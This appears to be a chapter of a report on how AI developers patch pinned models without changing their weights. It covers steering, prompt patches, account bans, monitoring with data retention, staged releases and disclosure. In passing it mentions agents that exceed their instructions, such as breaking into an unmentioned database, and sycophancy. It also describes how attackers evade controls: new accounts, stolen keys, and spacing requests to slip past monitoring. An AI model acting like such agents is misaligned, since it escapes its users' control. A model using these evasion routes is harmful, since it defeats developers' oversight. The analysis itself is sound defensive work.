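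Karvonen and Marks then left the prompt alone and changed the model's activations, the same numbers that linear probes read. They recorded activations while a model read short artificial texts about people from each group, and calculated the average for each group at every layer of the model. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1 along which the model represents race. A second direction represents gender. The position of an activation v along the direction is the sum of the products of their entries, written ⟨v, u⟩. If b is the midpoint between the positions of the two group averages, the edit for one direction is

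v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u.

Suppose the average for White applicants is 5 and the average for Black applicants is 1, so b is 3. The edit moves a CV at 4.6 and a CV at 1.2 to 3 and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. Applying the edit to every token at every layer usually reduced the gap to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. The gap also fell when the CVs had no revealing names and the model could infer race only from membership of a college's alumni network. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, the four models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

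Activation steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. Additive steering, one of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5, adds a steering vector to the activations. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a given direction. Karvonen and Marks used affine editing, which moves that part to a chosen neutral value. They preferred it because ablation damaged some models, such as Google's Gemma 3, so badly that the models stopped giving valid answers.

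These methods all change the computation but not the stored weights. If the developer switches the edit off, the next answer comes from the original computation. A developer can therefore use steering without breaking a promise that covers only the weights, even though steering could change every answer. But integrators could reasonably argue that steering breaks Anthropic's vaguer promise not to change a model's "configuration".

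Integrators can't steer a commercial model because the API doesn't give them its activations. Karvonen and Marks had the same problem and tested the edit only on open models. The model's developer can access the activations, but neutralising race and gender in every request could spoil a medical answer or an essay on civil rights. The developer would probably need a classifier to recognise hiring requests so that it could apply the edit only to them.

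### Instructions that compete with a habit

No user asked for biased decisions or goblins. In both cases the instruction had to overcome a tendency in the weights. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a very simple version of this problem. He wrote 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not to use that word. The model answered each prompt 16 times. Rana had also measured P, the probability that the model would give the word without the instruction. The share of answers that broke the rule was roughly

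1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P)).

This gives 5% when P is near 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is near 1, though individual prompts varied widely. The instruction was therefore least reliable when the habit was strongest, which is when a developer most needs it.

Naming a forbidden word can even make the model more likely to use it. Among the prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the rule, the instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of cases. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) compares this to the way people think of something more when told not to, and reports that the effect grew stronger when a long or related passage followed the instruction. In a coding session, thousands of words of code may follow the instruction.

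Rana's percentages can't be used to predict how Codex would behave, because he tested one small model and a one-word answer leaves few ways to avoid the forbidden word. But he also suggests wording instructions so that they don't name the target and, for strong habits, filtering the finished answer. Both suggestions are relevant to the goblin patch, which names six creatures. OpenAI could, for example, have told GPT-5.5 to explain code in plain technical terms. A filter for the word "goblin" would also be easy to write, though it would need a way to rewrite the sentence. Filters that match keywords or patterns would not catch flattery.

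### Instructions that compete with the user

An instruction can also fail when a user asks for what it prohibits. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested this on 32 model configurations from several companies. They wrote 499 scenarios in which a rule in the system prompt conflicts with the user's request, and ran each scenario five times. In one scenario, the rule forbids the word "example", and the user either tells the model to say it or, less directly, asks for a couple of examples.

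When a request conflicted with the system prompt's rule, the models followed the rule in 84.6% of cases on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. When the request was compatible with the rule, the average success rate was 96.6%, so most of the failures came from the conflict. The test predates the GPT-6 models, which may do better. A 98.3% success rate still means 17 failures in every 1,000 conflicting requests. A company could accept that for a rule against flattery, but not for a rule against helping with a weapon, because an attacker can keep trying.

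Models stayed within limits on topic and attitude 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on calling any tools only 53.2% of the time. If a pinned model misuses a tool, the developer should disconnect the tool rather than tell the model not to use it.

The wording of the rules also affected the results. McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of the same rules on 99 scenarios in which the user directly asked for a violation. The table gives the pass rate for each version.

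| Version of the rule | Average of 32 | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen 3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 78.3 | 98.4 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 33.1 |
| With clauses against attempts to override it | 93.2 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 88.6 | 70.6 |
| With a scripted refusal as well | 85.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 41.1 | 82.0 |

The firmer wording eliminated about two thirds of the failures. To pass in the last row, models also had to give the prescribed refusal, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that they broke the original rule more often. But DeepSeek's result shows that a longer instruction doesn't always work better, so a developer has to test it on the exact version it wants to patch.

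Earlier results were less encouraging. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that separating system and user messages did not create a reliable order of priority, even for simple formatting conflicts. Changes in wording helped only modestly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites another 2025 benchmark in which stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. McCauley's wording was also more specific, attaching the warning to a particular rule.

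A prompt can also contain too many rules for a model to follow. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each telling the model to output certain text under a certain condition. Although no user tried to make the models break the rules, the pass rates of all five models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, approached zero as the number of rules grew. Real system prompts that the researchers collected contained 5.1 rules on average. A developer that adds a hidden sentence for every flaw it discovers would make it harder for the model to follow the integrator's own rules. In its prompting guide, OpenAI advises integrators not to carry every old instruction over to a new model, and the same advice makes sense for a developer's patches.

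Developers can also strengthen an instruction without rewording it. Mu and colleagues got better obedience from classifier-free guidance, a change to the sampling step. In its usual form, the program calculates the score of each candidate token twice, once with the system prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

z = z(without) + g × (z(with) − z(without)), where g is greater than 1.

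If the system prompt lowers a word's score from 4 to 3 and g is 2, the word's final score is 2. The weights stay the same, but each token takes about twice as much computation. Another method, InstABoost, increases the model's attention to the instruction during generation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* notes that this improves obedience in general but doesn't guarantee that the higher-ranking instruction wins when two conflict.

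## Acting on accounts, users and permitted uses

Classifiers and injected instructions work on the text of a request, whoever sends it. A developer can also act on the sender by prohibiting a use, blocking a person, cutting off a company's access or giving a trusted group more freedom than everyone else.

### What a usage policy does by itself

When a developer prohibits a use in its usage policy, that use becomes a breach of contract. The model still answers the same requests in the same way, so the prohibition only has an effect if people respond to it.

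Honest companies usually follow a developer's terms of use. To limit the harm from the hiring bias that Karvonen and Marks measured, a developer could prohibit customers from letting a pinned version decide on its own who gets an interview. A recruitment agency that knew and followed this rule would have its staff make these decisions, so the bias would probably do less damage, and the developer wouldn't have to detect anything.

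A scammer will ignore the policy. To stop them, the developer has to do four things, each harder than writing the rule: notice the breach, trace it to a person or company, keep enough records to show a pattern, and apply a sanction the scammer can't easily avoid.

### From a flagged request to a lost account

OpenAI publishes much of its procedure for API customers. The mildest measure against a suspicious user is to delay streamed answers, as described earlier. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

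OpenAI can block a single end user instead, but only if the integrator sends safety identifiers, which are optional. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policy, it blocks that user's identifier, and every later request with that identifier fails. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block stays in place. For now, it may restrict identifiers over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, but it warns that the criteria can change. Since June 2026, OpenAI has given integrators a dashboard that shows blocked requests by identifier.

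Suppose a homework app has 50,000 users who each send ten harmless requests a day. Five of them also try to get instructions for making a toxic gas, and the classifier flags 40 of these requests a day from each of the five. It also flags 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 250 a day.

| One week at the app | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that OpenAI sees | 3,150 from one organisation | 280 from each of five users, about 1,750 spread over the rest |
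| Whom OpenAI can block | The organisation | The five users |
| Innocent users who lose access | 49,995 | Probably none |

More than half of the flags are false, so without identifiers OpenAI can't tell a dangerous app from a large one with a few dangerous users. With identifiers, the false flags matter much less, because an average innocent user gets one about every 200 days, and in a typical week no innocent user would get three or more. OpenAI can therefore still pick out these five, even with a classifier too inaccurate to justify blocking anyone over one flag.

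This calculation assumes that false alarms fall on users at random. In practice, a chemistry teacher might set off the classifier several times in one evening, so someone should read a user's requests before permanently blocking the account.

The company behind the app could also find the five users without sending identifiers, by matching OpenAI's errors with its own login records, if it had kept them. It would have to do this within about a week. In an older thread on OpenAI's forum, *API Policy Violation Warning*, a programmer whose app had thousands of users feared he would need more than 14 days to identify the problem and deploy a fix. Another member advised him to send a code for each user, which might make OpenAI less likely to block his entire account.

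The integrator remains responsible even when it uses identifiers. OpenAI expects it to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, and an organisation can lose its access if violations continue.

### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Developers also loosen safeguards for particular accounts. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for people who defend computer systems, has had two levels since 7 August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval and covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). It offers models trained for this work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, so its users get different weights as well as different rules. OpenAI also runs a special access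 programme that gives biologists and other life scientists less restricted versions of its services.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two similar schemes. The Cyber Verification Program gives defenders some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives researchers Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards suited to professional research. All safeguards outside the life sciences stay in place, so a criminal who takes over an approved biologist's account doesn't also get help with hacking. This is more cautious than the arrangement at the June launch, when approved customers got Mythos 5 with none of Fable 5's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

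Giving vetted users access makes it easier to justify a strict default for everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people want a model to write working exploits, of whom 9,900 defend software and 100 are criminals. Blocking everyone stops the 100 criminals but also turns away the 9,900 defenders, who will press the developer to relax the rule for everybody. If a vetting programme admits 8,000 of the defenders and, by mistake, two criminals, the default block still stops 98 criminals but turns away only 1,900 defenders.

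Those 1,900 are unlikely to be a random sample, because a bank's security team can prove what it does far more easily than a student or freelancer. Access also depended on location. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to extend access to other countries. Legitimate defenders elsewhere had to use the default model, which sends requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to an Opus model.

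### Keeping records without reading customers' secrets

Many businesses buy AI models under zero data retention, which means that the developer discards each request after processing it. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but no one can look back for a pattern. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks on safeguards, and larger operations such as espionage or extortion, become visible only across many requests. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore kept business customers' prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days, even if the customers had zero retention for other models. Its staff could not read this data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, for example after an automated flag. A log they could not alter recorded each access.

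Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these firms had to notify their own customers and change contracts if another company was to hold their data, and strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports.

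When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use both Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exception mainly to customers' internal applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it from customers who misuse it. For these customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring it had called necessary in June. The risk was probably modest, because Anthropic chose who was eligible and kept its real-time classifiers running, but the decision suggests that the June rule was broader than it had to be.

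The new system went into public beta in late November. It still requires 30 days of records, but customers can keep them in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the records for about 15 minutes. If it finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with details. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the case file the software creates for the customer's security team contains no prompts or answers.

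The customer therefore has to investigate. A bank whose key was stolen will want to do this quickly, but a company that is itself the culprit has no reason to, and Anthropic has only an alert as evidence.

OpenAI previewed a similar system two weeks before Anthropic, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected violation, which it can use to decide on a sanction. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can send it the relevant records, so an innocent company may have to give up some privacy to show that it did nothing wrong. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention.

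Neither company has shown how long records need to last. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for a "meaningful" period without explaining why it should be 30 days. Suppose a project takes 20 suspicious requests, and the monitoring software reacts when it finds six from one customer in its records. With 30 days of records, an attacker has to space requests about six days apart to avoid detection, so the project takes nearly four months. With 7 days of records, the attacker could finish in about four weeks. Longer retention slows a patient attacker, but it also keeps more confidential material in storage at any time.

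### What the bans show

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company banned more accounts than this, but the analysis includes only cases with enough detail to study. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators.

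Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Part of this rise could come from changes in which accounts Anthropic detected or could document. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a count of techniques is a poor guide to which accounts investigators should examine first.

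None of these numbers measures how much harm the bans prevented. Measuring that would require knowing how long each account was active before the ban and what its owner did next.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case in which criminals broke into companies and also stole their keys for AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer. Closing the account would punish the victim, so it is better to revoke the key and issue a new one.

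Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5's stricter safeguards and retention rule may not explain this, because Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months and the report includes only operations that Anthropic detected.

Developers sometimes learn of misuse from other companies. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The scammers had used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling schemes, among others. A request for a friendly message to a stranger looks harmless to a classifier, but WhatsApp is better placed to notice when the same message has gone to thousands of people.

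### How people get round account controls

A banned user can open a new account. If a developer takes three days to detect and ban each account, and the user needs ten minutes to open another, he has access 99.8% of the time. Blocking new accounts from the sensitive feature for two days cuts this to 60%, but it also delays honest new users, and someone who opens accounts in advance avoids the delay. Anthropic says large-scale distillation often relies on thousands of fake accounts.

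Distillers had been exploiting one way of editing earlier parts of a conversation, so with Fable 5.1 Anthropic removed this option for API accounts created on or after 1 September. Existing accounts keep it until a future model, which gives honest integrators time to adapt their software but also leaves the option open to distillers with older accounts.

OpenAI says it may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post. This depends on recognising the same person behind two accounts. How reliably a safety identifier does that depends on the integrator's own checks. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, so someone who starts a new session gets a new identifier. When several people share a login, one person's misuse can get all of them blocked.

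Resellers add another step at which a user's identity can get lost. The software company Vercel runs a gateway to other companies' models and lets programmers attach a safety identifier to each request. If an intermediary doesn't pass the identifiers on, OpenAI sees one large customer, as it did with the homework app. A dishonest integrator could also supply false identifiers. OpenAI's sanction against the whole organisation gives integrators and resellers a reason to know their users.

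Some facts about a user can't be checked in time. An internet or billing address gives a rough location but not citizenship, which is why the June order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

Finally, a banned user can go to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's models. The 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after OpenAI had acted against it, and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other video models. A ban by one developer won't stop such a group unless other developers learn about it, so OpenAI and Anthropic both share intelligence about these groups with other companies.

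### Flaws that suit this layer

Account controls work best when a few people cause most of the harm and need many requests to do it. In the homework app, blocking 0.01% of users would end nearly all the dangerous requests, at least until those users returned. Account controls also work well against distillation and long hacking campaigns, because each takes many requests and leaves a pattern. A ban, like a patch made after an attack, usually comes too late if one answer can cause a disaster.

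Account bans and usage restrictions do very little about flaws that harm ordinary users. Suppose a pinned model gives a wrong medicine dose in one of every 10,000 answers, and a health app sends it 500,000 questions a day. About 50 people a day get a wrong dose, and they are mostly different people each time. None of them has broken a rule, and banning them would not protect anyone who asks tomorrow. The developer could prohibit integrators from using the model for dosage advice, and responsible ones would comply, but their users would lose the service. The sycophancy in one version of GPT-4o was another flaw that harmed ordinary users.

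Anthropic's new monitoring covers criminals and also agents that exceed their instructions, such as one that breaks into a database its user never mentioned. These agents are harder to deal with because, although suspending the account may end that incident, every other customer's agent runs on the same weights and could do the same thing.

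## Releasing a patch without breaking dependent software

Integrators pin a model version to keep its answers stable, but any patch to the serving layers can change those answers. Even a patch that fixes the reported flaw can make the system refuse legitimate requests it used to answer or let through harmful requests that the safeguards used to block.

### New refusals and new misses

The two regressions can mask each other. tianpan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, a programmer's essay, gives the example of a developer retuning a classifier to refuse less, which lowers the share of prohibited requests it catches in one category from 99% to 92%. Suppose a service gets 1,000 prohibited requests in that category and a million harmless requests a day, and the same update makes the classifier stricter on some harmless topic.

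| Requests per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 920 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 | 570 |
| All blocked requests | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 80 |

A chart of blocked requests would be flat, although eight times as many harmful requests now get through.

Complaints would reveal only the 70 additional refusals, because people notice at once when an ordinary question is refused, while someone who gets forbidden help has no reason to report it. Such help also looks like any other answer in the logs. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore get many that favor loosening its classifiers and almost none that favor tightening them.

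### The developer's release steps

Before release, the developer should run the old and new safeguards on harmful and harmless examples held back from training. Cunningham and colleagues tested their linear probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not trained on. Splitting the data by person matters because people reuse tricks, so a classifier trained on some of a person's attacks will more easily catch the rest. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

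This step is the developer's best chance to find new misses, since the harmful examples already have labels. But a test set becomes less trustworthy once the developer tunes the system on it. Cunningham's team chose how much weight to give the probe and the separate classifier by looking at the test results, which may make the combination look slightly better than it is. Equal weights worked almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

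The next step is a silent trial on live traffic, in which the new classifier runs but blocks nothing. Anthropic ran a month-long trial of this kind for its 2026 system. Such a trial reveals refusals on topics that nobody thought to include in the test set, and shows how much computing the patch will need. Reviewers can learn most from the requests on which the old and new classifiers disagree. These include new refusals, which only the new classifier flags, and harmful requests that the update would start to miss, which only the old one flags and complaints never reveal.

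An urgent repair can't wait a month, but a busy service doesn't need that long to test it. A service with 10 million exchanges a day handles about 417,000 in an hour, and a classifier that flags 0.05% of them would flag about 208. That is enough to notice that refusals have doubled, but not to notice a problem in one small industry. Injected instructions are harder to test silently, because the developer would have to generate a second answer to each request and would get no user reactions to it.

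In a staged release, the developer turns the patch on for a small share of accounts, then for more. This catches failures in other people's software, such as a program that automatically resends every refused request. The first stage has to be large enough to include the software that will fail. If a patch breaks one integrator in 500, a stage of 300 accounts has a 45% chance of including an affected integrator, while a stage of 2,000 has a 98% chance. The developer should also choose whole accounts rather than random requests, so that an integrator doesn't get both versions in one conversation. But when an attack is dangerous, a slow release leaves most accounts open to it. The developer may have to patch everyone at once and accept more false positives for a while, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

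If the developer tells integrators when a patch went live, they can rerun their own tests. The developer can't run these tests itself, because only the integrator knows which answers its product depends on.

Finally, the developer needs a way to undo the change, so it should keep the previous classifier or instruction ready to run and record what each release changed. Undoing a change of tone is harmless, but undoing a safeguard reopens the gap it closed, so it makes sense to prepare a compromise for safeguards in advance, such as restoring the old classifier with a lower threshold.

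### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic skipped or shortened some of these steps in the spring of 2026, when users complained for weeks that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so an integrator with its own prompt and a pinned ID would have seen no change.

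In one of the changes, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make Claude Opus 4.7 write less. The model tends to write at length, which helps with hard problems but uses more tokens. The instruction limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the new prompt internally for several weeks, found no regression, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

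While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after its release. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which is a reason to test the whole prompt as well as each addition. Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had also received an instruction written for the behavior of a newer model. Anthropic has since added guidance that such changes should apply only to the model they target.

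A drop of this size is easy to miss. Anthropic doesn't say what the 3% refers to, but suppose the share of programming tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%. The engineers would need about 3,800 tasks per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop if they tested the old and new prompts on separate samples. Running both prompts on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but a few dozen tasks would still provide little evidence.

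The other two changes made the cause harder to find. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, because long reasoning could make the screen appear frozen. Anthropic explained the change in the product and made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, so the notice alone did not protect them. After complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

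On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product failed to reveal the bug, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

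Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Staged releases would have helped, because Anthropic could have compared accounts with a given change to accounts without it. It now promises to release any change that might make the model less capable gradually, with trial periods and broader tests. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and have more of its staff use the public version.

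InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one Reddit user still found instructions calling for brevity after the announced reversal. The user quotes phrases such as "short and concise", not the word limits that Anthropic described, so both accounts could be true if Anthropic removed one line and left others. Customers can also learn a lot from their own logs. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and did less research first. Her results roughly match Anthropic's explanation, though the post-mortem doesn't confirm all of them.

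### Early evidence that behaviour changes

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early case for monitoring in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These were separate dated versions, so the study did not test whether a pinned version changes, but it shows what can happen to software that moves from one snapshot to the next. Of 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June, although with so few questions chance could explain that rise.

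In another test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had got better at these problems, but its new formatting would break software that ran its output directly.

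Many readers took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change while its capability stays the same. The study's coding test checked only whether the code ran as delivered. Its mathematics test asked whether numbers were prime but used only prime numbers. GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so the June version looked far worse than it was.

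Chen and colleagues revised the study, testing code without the marks and adding 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell from 84% to 51%. But their composites included easy ones, such as multiples of 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only numbers without small factors and found all the versions equally poor. The critics agreed with Chen and colleagues that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model is as capable as before.

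### What an integrator can measure

An integrator can run a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and compare the results over time. The tests have to match the product's own setup, including the platform, because platforms may filter the same model differently. Microsoft's service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. These tests matter most for automated software. A person notices a bad answer and tries again, but a program may carry the mistake through several more tasks before anyone sees it, as one user quoted by InfoQ points out.

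The number of prompts depends on how small a change the integrator wants to detect. If the refusal rate is p₁ in one period and p₂ in the next, each period needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To tell a 1% refusal rate from a 2% rate, the integrator needs 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts in each period. With 200 prompts, it would expect two refusals before the change and four after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

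Yet tianpan.co recommends a daily set of only fifty to a few hundred prompts. This can work if the prompts are near the boundary of what the model refuses. Distinguishing a 30% refusal rate from a 45% one takes only about 160 prompts per period. The integrator can also compare each prompt's result with its earlier one. If six prompts switch from an answer to a refusal and none switches back, a result this lopsided would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A small set of borderline prompts is therefore good for detecting that the boundary has moved, but the integrator needs thousands of prompts that resemble real traffic to estimate what share of customers' requests now fail.

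An integrator who tests daily, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would get about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence as an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 if the service hasn't changed. In that case, a properly built running e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the integrator checks it.

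Cheaper methods detect a change without measuring its effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice, so that a tiny change in the model can reverse their order. It reports that this costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked the token probabilities of 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, which many companies host. Neither method is designed for safety classifiers, and both would probably miss an update that never blocks the test prompts.

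The integrator should also log the category of every refusal in live use. If refusals in the cyber category triple while customers ask the same kinds of questions, a classifier has probably changed. Running the test set on a second pinned snapshot helps locate the change, because if both snapshots' results shift on the same day, that suggests a change in a component they share.

New misses are much harder for integrators to find. tianpan.co recommends including clearly prohibited requests in the daily set, but a developer may treat repeated requests like these as misuse and restrict the account. Integrators are safer agreeing on the test with the developer first, or using only requests that mildly violate the product's own rules. If misses are unacceptable in the product, the integrator needs its own filter.

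The integrator can test the fallback model with the same prompts. It should also simulate refusals, both before an answer begins and halfway through one, to check that its software switches models correctly. Without these tests, the integrator may discover a fault in its fallback only when a faulty patch forces it to switch.

### The dispute over notice

Integrators could do this with less effort if developers told them what had changed. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse but thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem, because programmers can't build dependable software on a platform that changes without explanation. A commenter quoted by InfoQ asked for similar disclosure after the Claude Code post-mortem: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed."

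Regulated firms and researchers need to know whether their evidence is still valid after a patch. A hospital that tested a tool on 5,000 old cases, for example, needs to know when a new classifier might have changed the results. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) makes the same point about published safety evaluations. If a developer changes a classifier or router without saying so, an evaluation may no longer describe the service people use, even though the weights are the same.

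Developers can make a strong case that an urgent repair can't wait through a notice period while an attack is spreading, and that a detailed description of the repair would help attackers get round it. Abraham and Bucknall also expect developers to resist disclosure rules because the rules would raise costs, expose them to audits and reduce their freedom to make changes.

The security arguments justify delaying and limiting what a developer discloses about a patch, but not keeping the patch secret. An attacker whose method stops working discovers the patch at the next attempt, while an honest integrator may take weeks to connect a few odd refusals with it. A short notice on the day of release could give the date, the affected model IDs, the general subject and the expected effect on harmless requests, without describing the attack. Anthropic did much of this when it returned Fable 5 to service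 and warned of more false positives in coding. Integrators would soon ignore notices if they received one for every trivial update, so a developer could use the silent trial to decide which updates to announce, such as those that change the decision on more than one request in 10,000.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A marked change in capability or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as a classifier, system prompt or router would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period, which could allow developers to make an emergency repair before disclosing it. They acknowledge that developers might tune their systems to the tests that set off the triggers while behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure.

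Current practice is far from this. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight keep a public changelog, but only two mark safety-relevant changes in it. None links its usage policy to particular model versions. One researcher scored the developers using only public material, so the counts don't include private notices to large customers. A co-author checked the evidence. In its documentation, Anthropic does not promise to notify integrators when it updates classifiers without changing the model ID.

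The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, covers safeguards but doesn't create a general duty to announce changes to them. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, lists input and output filtering as an example of a safety measure. Developers that sign the code must describe all their safety measures in a report to the EU's AI Office, and must update the report if something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

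A routine patch that makes a classifier stricter would probably not meet this test, though the jailbreak that prompted it might. Loosening a classifier could meet it if the original case for release relied on that classifier. The assessment must come first only if replacing a separate classifier counts as a change "to a model", which is less clear. The developer sends the updated report to the AI Office, normally within five business days, but not to integrators. The code's transparency chapter, also published by the European Commission (2025), commits developers to keep their model documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that integrate the model. It doesn't mention classifier updates in that commitment, so a developer and an integrator could disagree about whether they are covered.

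Integrators can also ask for notice in their contracts. tianpan.co says some large customers already have such terms, and suggests asking to opt out of automatic classifier updates for a given snapshot. A developer could reasonably agree to give notice but refuse the opt-out for dangerous subjects, because attackers would look for accounts that still had the old classifier.

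## Flaws that only a new model removes

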